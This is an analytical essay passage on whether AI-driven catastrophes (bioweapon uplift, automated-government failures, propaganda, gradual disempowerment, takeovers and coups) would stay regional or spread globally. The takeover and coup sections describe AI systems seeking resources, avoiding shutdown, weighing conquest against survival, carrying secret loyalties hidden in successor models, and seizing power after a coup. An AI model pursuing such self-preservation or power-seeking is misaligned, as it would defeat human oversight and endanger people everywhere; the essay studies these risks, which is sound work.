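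Anthropic judges its Claude models against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a capable team to make a new weapon that does far more damage than COVID-19.

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and it released the model with extra safeguards. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has passed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

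The two thresholds affect the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues differently. Help with known weapons mainly raises c, the chance that a catastrophe starts, because doctors may already have tests, and perhaps vaccines, for a known disease. Help with new weapons could also raise g, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, because an expert team might choose a disease that existing defences work poorly against.

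Anthropic thinks its models fall short of CB-2 because of how they performed in tests with expert users. In one trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make it fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, while those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and every plan contained at least one. Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts rate the model's help with biological and chemical weapons, and none gave it the highest rating.

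In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's results for its November model. In another exercise for experts, no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out only in September. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not passed CB-2, but doubts that such tests will give advance warning when a later model does.

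In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists in five cases for using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). This does not show that any of them wanted a weapon, and the judgements come from the company that sells the models. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient. But Anthropic's safeguards protect only its own service, and no company can block users of open-weight models, so the protection lasts only while the most capable models stay on company servers.

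### Earlier warnings and faster vaccines

AI can also help defenders, most directly by spotting an outbreak sooner. If cases double every 4.2 days, an outbreak found ten days earlier is about a fifth of the size. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) describes AI as changing how people build disease surveillance systems. One promising use is to pick out unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or patients' samples, which could reveal a silent disease before doctors noticed anything unusual.

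An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data, warned its customers about the pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, an alert service run by people, had reported it the day before. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

Design is already the fastest step in developing a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first Western approval of a COVID-19 vaccine, which went to a different company's product, came in December, nearly 11 months after the genome was published. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI system that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved very little. AI might help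 more by designing vaccines in advance against whole families of viruses, or by predicting which candidates would fail in trials.

Governments and vaccine makers aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. At the early growth rate of COVID-19, cases would double almost 24 times in 100 days, turning one case into about 15 million. So even a vaccine developed that fast could not contain such an outbreak unless something else kept R close to 1 until the vaccine arrived. Islands could do that by closing their borders for a long time, as many did in 2020.

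### How many days there would be to respond

A disease that doesn't pass between people would be the most likely to stay regional. In 2001, letters containing anthrax, posted to American journalists and senators, infected 22 people and killed five, but the patients infected nobody else. A disease that spreads only after people look ill could also stay mostly in one region if the few travellers who carried it abroad reached countries that could isolate patients, as Nigeria did. A disease with as much silent spread as COVID-19 would probably become global unless officials found it extremely early.

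The number of days depends on how large the outbreak is when doctors recognise it. The first infected traveller probably left China when about 3,000 people had COVID-19, judging from the estimates of Chinazzi and colleagues and a doubling time of 4.2 days. Ebola reached Lagos when there were about 1,100 known cases. Suppose, then, that an outbreak first goes abroad at about 2,000 cases. If doctors recognise it at n cases and it doubles every T days, officials have about

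T × log₂(2,000 / n)

days before that happens.

| Cases when doctors recognise the outbreak | Doubling every 4 days | Doubling every 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 days | 80 days |
| 500 | 8 days | 30 days |
| 2,000 or more | None | None |

These are rough averages, and an outbreak near a busy international airport would spread abroad sooner. A 90 percent cut in travel would add about 13 days in the first column and 50 in the second. If an attacker released the disease in several countries at once, it would be international from the start.

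In Wuhan, 23 days passed between the announcement of the pneumonia cluster and the closure of the city. A response that slow would come two days too late for a disease whose cases doubled every four days, even if doctors had recognised it at 50 cases. If cases doubled every 15 days, officials would have almost two months to spare.

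## Do failures of AI-run government and false information cross borders?

Most failures of government stay within one country, because each country has its own laws, courts and records. A wrongly calculated tax bill doesn't cause wrong bills abroad the way an infected traveller can start an outbreak there. Failures of government can still affect other countries if several governments buy the same faulty system or copy the same bad policy, or if a state collapses and its people flee. False information can cross borders without any of these conditions, because people in a hundred countries can read the same rumour within minutes.

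### How much governments have handed to AI

Most governments use AI to help their staff, and few let it make important decisions alone. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 mostly rich countries, excluding the United States and Germany. In 2023 and 2024, 35 of them used AI somewhere in government. Thirty-one used it for internal work such as sorting documents, 27 for public services, and 13 to support policymaking. Only 11 audited their AI systems after putting them into use.

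Albania has made the boldest claim to AI-run government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella to his cabinet, an AI system that had begun as a chatbot on the government's website. He promised that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, according to Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court, Channels TV reported, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's constitution requires a minister to be a physical person. Nearly a year later, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors were by then accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though not the one for Diella.

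In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a larger plan to have agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, run half of its government sectors and services within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The first four agents, launched in May, work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes them mostly as tools that support staff, so the government has given AI much less control than the announcement suggests.

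Human control can also weaken without any such plan. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), officials from several governments agreed that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

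### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

The best-documented failures of automated government are older and involved much simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and didn't use AI in the modern sense, compared the income that welfare recipients reported every two weeks with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

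Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would treat that person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and would demand some of the benefits back.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Two mothers told a later royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A tribunal member ruled against several of the debts in 2017, but the government did not appeal or change the scheme. It did not stop using the method until November 2019, when it conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It later repaid the money.

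In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A family could lose its whole childcare allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some parents owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model gave each application a risk score, and Amnesty International found that foreign nationality raised the score. Officials checked the applications with high scores but couldn't see why a score was high, so their review was a weak safeguard.

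The model caused only part of this harm. The law was harsh, the highest administrative court upheld a harsh reading until October 2019, and officials also pursued whole groups of parents without using the model. Journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents exposed the scandal. The authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

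Nearly all the victims of each scheme lived under the government that ran it. Robodebt relied on Australian tax records and welfare rules, so it could not bill welfare recipients in Canada. Each country could also end its scheme through its own courts, without foreign help. Borders limited how many people the schemes reached, but each scheme still ran for years. Neither was a catastrophe on the scale of a war or pandemic, although a similar error in a system that distributed food or medicine could kill many more people.

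### Shared suppliers and copied policies

National records and courts protect people less when many governments rely on the same AI model. The OECD's study found that governments use commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat. Albania's agency built Diella on models from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. Even different companies' models make similar errors, so officials who rely on them in many countries could wrongly reject the same kinds of applicants.

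But governments that buy from the same supplier don't always share its failures. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in the American state of Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the decisions were wrong. FAST Enterprises, one of the system's suppliers, also provided tax software to New Zealand and Finland. But the false accusations stayed in Michigan. They came largely from rules that the state used to decide who had committed fraud. A general-purpose AI model would probably spread failures more easily, because its supplier can update it for every customer at once and officials may leave more of the judgement to it.

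When a shared model fails, victims may struggle to hold a foreign supplier responsible. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, victims have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also liable. A national court could order its own government to stop using a product, as long as the government had another way to do the work, but the court would have less power to make the supplier fix the flaw for everyone else.

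The public's use of AI can also strain many governments at once. Language models make it easy to write an appeal, a complaint or a request for documents. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of surges in such submissions across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than the year before, which they largely blamed on AI-generated claims. Schmitz and colleagues judge from past experience that governments can stop most of these surges. Charging fees is the quickest remedy, but it also keeps out poor people with good claims. Each country can respond without waiting for others, so the surges are unlikely to grow into an international failure.

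Governments can also copy a policy before anyone knows it fails. Pension privatisation is a clear example, though it didn't involve AI. Chile replaced its state pension with private accounts in 1981, and 29 more countries had privatised all or part of their systems by 2014, according to a 2018 study from the International Labour Organization. Many did so in the 1990s, before the high fees and low pensions became obvious. By 2018, 18 of the 30 had at least partly reversed the change.

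The number of countries that copy a bad policy depends on how long its failure takes to show. If the number of adopters doubles every T months and the failure shows after F months, one adopter becomes about

2^(F/T)

by then. Robodebt ran for 40 months before the government gave it up. If the number of countries with such a scheme had doubled every year, about ten would have had one by the time Australia stopped. Publishing errors early would make F shorter, and a government that judges its ministers on speed makes T shorter.

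### When a state collapses

No automated system has yet brought down a government. A failure like Robodebt would probably do so only if it stopped wages, pensions or food supplies for much of the population and officials could not go back to paper. If a state did collapse, neighbouring countries would suffer whatever the cause.

Economists have measured these spillovers. *The Cost of Failing States and the Limits to Sovereignty* (Chauvet, Collier and Hoeffler, 2007) estimated that failing states cost the world about $276 billion a year and that their neighbours bore much of it. The World Bank estimated in 2020 that the war in Syria had cut yearly economic growth by 1.2 percentage points in Iraq, 1.6 in Jordan and 1.7 in Lebanon. More than six million refugees left Syria, most of them for neighbouring countries, although hundreds of thousands reached Europe in 2015 alone.

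Salehyan and Gleditsch (2006) found in *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* that countries that take in refugees from neighbouring states are more likely to have a civil war. Most such countries stay peaceful, and the main danger comes from fighters who cross the border among the refugees, bringing weapons and allies. In *Contagion or Confusion?*, Buhaug and Gleditsch (2008) tested whether civil wars cluster only because neighbouring countries tend to be similarly poor and badly governed. These similarities explained part of the clustering, but wars also spread across borders, especially where the same ethnic group lived on both sides.

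The worst recent case is Rwanda, where the genocide of 1994 killed more than half a million people. About two million others then fled the country, including many of the killers, and Rwanda's army followed them into what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war and its effects killed 5.4 million people there between 1998 and 2007, mostly through disease and hunger. Other researchers think that figure is far too high, but even a fifth of it would probably exceed the number killed in Rwanda. The catastrophe therefore spread beyond Rwanda, though most of its deaths were in central Africa.

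An AI-caused collapse in a small state would probably spread, with most of the harm in neighboring countries. The collapse of a large grain exporter or a nuclear power could do much more damage far away.

### How fast a panic spreads

The American bank runs of March 2023 show how fast a panic can spread, although AI had no known part in them. On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bonds. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and shared warnings by message and on social media. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took ten days to withdraw about $17 billion.

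The panic spread to other banks but brought down few of them. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024, *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Only two of them failed that month, and First Republic followed in May. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and most were less exposed because government insurance covered a larger share of their deposits.

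Governments also stopped the panic quickly. On Sunday 12 March, American officials guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks and offered emergency loans to others. The next morning HSBC bought Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary for £1, in a sale the Bank of England had arranged. The panic also hit Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank that customers had been leaving for months, and within a week the Swiss government had arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. The runs spread to Europe within days, but serious damage abroad was mostly limited to a bank that was already weak.

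A false report can cause panic, as a real loss can, if people act before they check it. In May 2023 an image that appeared to be AI-generated showed an explosion near the Pentagon, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until local officials said there had been no explosion. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented article in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and he publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was fictitious, and the dispute did not escalate.

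### What AI propaganda achieves

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to write and translate, but it may reach few people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the network's English site had only about 1,000 visitors a month.

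Such articles could reach more people through chatbots that draw on them. In early 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a rate of only 5 percent in a separate test with different questions. They think chatbots mainly repeat such claims when reliable sources have written little on the subject. If that is right, chatbots are most likely to repeat false claims in small languages and about new crises, where there is little reliable reporting.

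The effect on people who do read AI propaganda can be large. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 8,000 Americans about claims from foreign propaganda. About 24 percent of those who read nothing agreed with the claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original articles and 44 percent of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers measured agreement immediately after reading, so the lasting effect could be much smaller.

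AI can also persuade people in several countries. Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate (*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*). In Canada and Poland, it moved opposing voters about 10 points toward the candidate on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 in the United States. These volunteers had agreed to talk, whereas a propagandist first has to get someone's attention. The results therefore suggest that AI can persuade people in many languages, but they don't show that it already changes what whole populations believe.

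### Warnings travel the same way

Cutting connections between countries to stop a rumour could make a disaster worse, because the same connections carry corrections and warnings. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. Scientists in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes, and the wave took around two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India. A warning could have saved many people on those coasts, but there was no system for delivering one.

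A correction can stop a rumour the way immunity stops a disease. Suppose each person who believes a rumour convinces 1.5 others on average. If a correction persuades a third of those people first, the average falls to 1, and if it persuades half of them, the average falls to 0.75 and the rumour dies out. But the correction has to arrive in time. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because they had no message ready.

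AI could help officials write and translate a correction within seconds. It could also help someone imitate an official warning, and people who have received several false warnings may ignore the next real one. Openness therefore helps containment most when the public can tell which warnings are real. An official channel that people already know protects them better than a general shutdown of social media, which would silence doctors and engineers as well as propagandists.

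### Could competition make every state hand over control?

All of these failures begin with a noticeable event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their institutions everywhere without such an event, and without any AI system trying to seize power.

Their argument starts from why institutions serve people. People influence governments and companies by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by doing work that those institutions need. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, for example, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would no longer need workers, and people would lose their main source of income. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

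The losses could then reinforce one another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, because companies that insist on close human oversight would lose to those that don't. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would make replacement more likely.

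In the milder outcome, people stay fairly rich while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the worst one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

A single government that hands over control to AI would not by itself cause a global catastrophe. The argument depends on each such government putting pressure on others to do the same, so that handovers spread slowly from country to country. Some of that pressure is already visible. When the Emirates launched its first AI agents, its AI minister warned that governments that fall behind face a widening capability gap.

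But competition destroys states much less often than it destroys companies. A company with higher costs than its rivals can go bankrupt within a year, while Cuba and North Korea have survived for decades with economies far behind their neighbours'. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 66 states that disappeared between 1816 and 2000, most of them by force, but finds that conquest of whole states became very rare after 1945. A country that kept humans in charge of its courts and tax office might therefore become poorer than its rivals and still survive. The pressure to automate is stronger in defence, where a government that fears invasion might automate its army even if it automated nothing else.

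Governments can also cooperate to reduce the pressure. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions (Aldane, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*). The testing and oversight body are only proposals. Digital identities would help officials see what an agent had done, but would not enable them to do its work themselves.

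States have often reversed bad policies, as Australia did with Robodebt and 18 countries did with private pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these reversals depended on voters, judges and journalists who still had influence, which they expect people to lose. Past reversals are therefore good evidence that a state can change course early, but weak evidence that it could do so after AI had replaced most of its workers and officials. A leader who used AI to seize power could end the chance of a reversal much sooner.

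*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another weakness of gradual scenarios, their assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. If the loss of human control damaged the economy badly enough, it might interrupt the supply of chips and electricity that AI needs. That could slow the process, though the same damage would hurt people.

The argument is more convincing that individual governments would face pressure than that all of them would give in. A few large states could prevent a global loss of control if they kept control themselves and retained the people who know how to run a government. If a ministry stopped hiring and 8 percent of its experienced staff left each year, it would have about two-thirds of them after five years and 43 percent after ten. A government that waited ten years to change course would first have to rebuild much of that knowledge.

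## Could a takeover by highly capable AI stop at a border?

In a takeover, an AI system or a small group of people using one would seize power on purpose, whereas governments could also lose control to AI gradually, without anyone trying to take it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts mostly worry about catastrophe from people using very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it. The International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 countries, concluded in early 2026 that the systems of the time could not yet cause such a loss of control. No AI takeover has happened, so most of the evidence comes from the history of coups and dictatorships and from arguments about what a much more capable system would aim for.

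### Why a takeover might spread

The argument that a takeover would not stop at a border starts from two ideas that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. First, a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not care about people. Second, very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers because it was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics.

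For a system like Minsky's, a border has no special importance. If power stations in France would help it, so would power stations in Brazil. A country that it left alone could also bomb its data centres or build a competing AI. The argument needs all of these premises:

| Premise | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| More resources serve its aims | It wants as much as possible of something, or wants to be ever more certain of success |
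| People abroad could interfere | They still have weapons, chips and engineers that could stop it |
| It plans far ahead | It gives weight to what happens many years from now |
| It can win abroad at an acceptable risk | It is far ahead of foreign armies and foreign AI, and can keep its own equipment running |
| None of its values holds it back | It doesn't care enough about foreigners, laws or promises to leave other countries alone |

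Some writers expect a superhuman AI to meet every condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) recalls in a review that in 2022 Yudkowsky had already described survival as "unattainable".

The premises about planning and risk depend on each other. Suppose an AI system controls one country, and people abroad have a 2 percent chance of destroying it each year. If it attacks them, it has a 90 percent chance of ending the danger for good and a 10 percent chance of being destroyed. If the system cared only about surviving the next five years, it would do slightly better by staying at home, where its chance of survival is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. Over 50 years, that chance falls to 36 percent, so attacking would be much better. A hostile and very capable system could therefore still stop at a border if it gave little weight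 to the distant future.

### What could leave some regions outside

The simplest reason a takeover might stop at a border is that the system has limited goals. An AI that a government built to defend its own territory, for example, might have no use for anyone else's. Limited goals would not fully protect other countries, though, because a system trying to guarantee its control of one country has a reason to weaken anyone who might take it back. It would leave them alone only if it accepted some risk of losing the country or also valued their safety.

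A system may also lack the means to expand further. It could have copies running in a hundred countries without governing any of them, because governing takes police, power stations and repair crews, or robots that can replace them. If it depended on a few large data centres, people could bomb them or cut off their power. An AI system that seized the United States would still depend on Taiwan for most of its new processors, which would limit how fast it could grow. But that dependence would also give it a strong reason to bring Taiwan under its control.

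Other countries would be harder to conquer if they had AI of their own. How much this helps depends on how quickly AI is improving. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader

2^(L/T)

times as capable. With a doubling time of a year, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4, which a larger army or a good defensive position might offset. If AI systems were improving themselves and capability doubled every month, the same lead would be worth a factor of 64.

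Even a system that wanted the whole world might accept a bargain if fighting for it was too risky. In the earlier example, a treaty that cut the yearly danger from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would give the system a 95 percent chance of surviving 50 years at home, compared with 90 percent if it attacked. The treaty would be hard to sustain, because an AI system growing faster than its rivals might keep its promise only until it could win easily, and governments that expected this might attack while they still had a chance.

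### A coup in one state

A takeover is most likely to stay in one country if people carry it out to rule that country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could seize a state with AI that outperforms the best human experts. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep the rest of the army from stepping in, but the plotters always needed some soldiers to obey them.

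AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The chief executive of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty before the army bought them. A few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to break into military computers or to design and build weapons in secret. These methods can support one another. If AI systems had replaced a company's researchers, an executive could order those systems to hide a loyalty in the next model. That model would then hide it in the one after, and no human employee would need to know.

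Most of these routes depend on the institutions of one state, so they give the plotters no direct control over a neighboring country's army. But if several allied armies bought their AI systems from the same company, a secret loyalty in those systems would be a common-cause failure, and a coup could begin in all of those countries on the same day. Davidson and colleagues recommend that each military use several independent suppliers, which would also make a coup across several countries harder.

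The outcome also depends on which state the plotters seize. In a small country with imported AI, they would still face much stronger neighbours. In the country with the most advanced AI, which Davidson and colleagues took to be the United States, they might eventually be able to dominate the rest of the world.

Plotters could also lose control of the AI they used. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Davidson and colleagues likewise think that the AI systems might take power for themselves after such a coup succeeded. Even if the plotters had wanted to rule only one country, the AI systems could then seek power beyond it.

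A coup may kill very few people, but the new rulers can cause a catastrophe once nobody can refuse their orders. The Khmer Rouge, who won Cambodia's civil war in 1975, caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people. Nearly all of those deaths were inside Cambodia, so the catastrophe was contained. It ended when Vietnam invaded and overthrew the regime.

### Would free neighbours bring the regime down?

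The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether totalitarian regimes end for lasting reasons or by luck. In extracts from a book chapter that he published on Econlib (2005), he notes that military defeat ended Nazi rule after less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. But he argues that a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from those rivals, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What these leaders see abroad may destroy their faith in the system.

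Caplan therefore thought the great technological danger was anything that solves the problem of succession. AI might solve it. Davidson and colleagues think that coup leaders could use AI systems to pursue their goals long after a human ruler would have died. If AI also did the state's scientific research, fewer of its people would need to learn from foreigners. A regime with such AI could survive next to free countries for much longer than Caplan's argument suggests.

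Free neighbours don't reliably end such regimes even without AI. North Korea has existed since 1948 beside a South Korea that became rich and democratic, and the Kim family has handed power down twice. North Korea's nuclear weapons and Chinese support make an invasion like Vietnam's far too dangerous. Caplan's argument is more convincing as a claim that a global regime would have fewer ways to end than a regional one. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, similarly argues that a world regime would have no rival to overthrow it and no successful free society to make its subjects restless.

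Davidson and colleagues also think outsiders could prevent permanent rule over a single state, unless countries had permanently bound themselves not to interfere. A territorial bargain that stopped a regime from expanding might therefore also protect it from the outsiders most able to remove it.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and it long predates today's AI. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, also describes the outcome as unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then secure its position.

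### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event with one main cause, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe builds from many smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions until one more shock causes a collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's account of a decisive AI catastrophe, the AI reaches every important system because all of them are connected to it, and each gain makes it harder to resist. If that is right, there is little chance of containing a takeover after it starts. People would have to prevent it, or make sure beforehand that some regions had power, weapons and communications that the AI could not reach.

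To illustrate an accumulative catastrophe, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 after years of AI-driven fraud, surveillance, unemployment and false information. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, the world could contain every early disaster and still collapse later. Suppose a country has 100 units of spare capacity, meaning money, stockpiles and public trust. Each crisis uses up 30 units, and the country rebuilds 10 a year. It recovers fully if crises come every three years, but if they come every two years, it falls 10 units further behind each time. The eighth crisis then leaves it with nothing, even if that crisis is no bigger than the first and none of the eight spread abroad.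 Containment would therefore have to include rebuilding spare capacity between crises. If most countries were running down their reserves, few could help others when a larger shock came.

The 2040 scenario is less persuasive about how local harm becomes global. Its last shock strikes three continents at once, so the attackers cause much of the spread directly. The scenario shows why weakened countries would cope badly with a worldwide attack, but not how a series of regional failures would become global. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations and historical data.

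The two kinds also call for different defences. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear weapons controls, and many separate bodies to watch for accumulating harm. Caplan warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to global totalitarianism. International inspectors are far from a world government, but his warning is a reason to let them check AI projects without giving them sole command of the most capable systems.

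### Could an AI reach everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. It then tried to disprove this by looking for ways AI could cause extinction using nuclear weapons, disease or a change in the climate.

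Dispersal protected people best against nuclear weapons. The team concluded that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. It would not rule out extinction, though it could not decide whether extinction was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Isolated communities would cut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team did consider the deliberate mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, but according to The Sociable's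 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it was unclear how AI would help bring this about.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the intent to do so, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without them. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present. If a pandemic killed the people who maintain power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the survivors.

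These findings are about survival and provide little evidence about containment. If 800,000 people survived out of 8 billion, humanity would have escaped extinction, but hardly any country would still function. The study deliberately excluded lesser catastrophes and examined whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. It mostly treated the threats one at a time, although the team acknowledged that a determined attacker might combine them and that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

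The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control without killing most people. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted. The organisation also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND studied.

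The objection is right that control can require far fewer deaths than extinction. But the example also shows that fear may make one country surrender and not its neighbor. The Dutch surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam, when the German army was already deep inside their country. Britain, protected by the Channel and a strong air force, kept fighting through months of bombing that killed more than 40,000 people. Whether other countries gave in to an AI would depend largely on whether they thought they could still resist.

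### Sabotage before a takeover

Governments might try to prevent a takeover by sabotaging the project that could lead to one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers are already close to being able to threaten each other with such sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

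The argument is that a race to superintelligence threatens other states however it ends. A winner that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, while one that kept control might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, leaving nothing to deter it from attacking. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere first, with anything from a secret cyberattack that spoils a model's training to missiles aimed at data centres. If every government expects such interference, none should dare to try for sole control of superintelligence.

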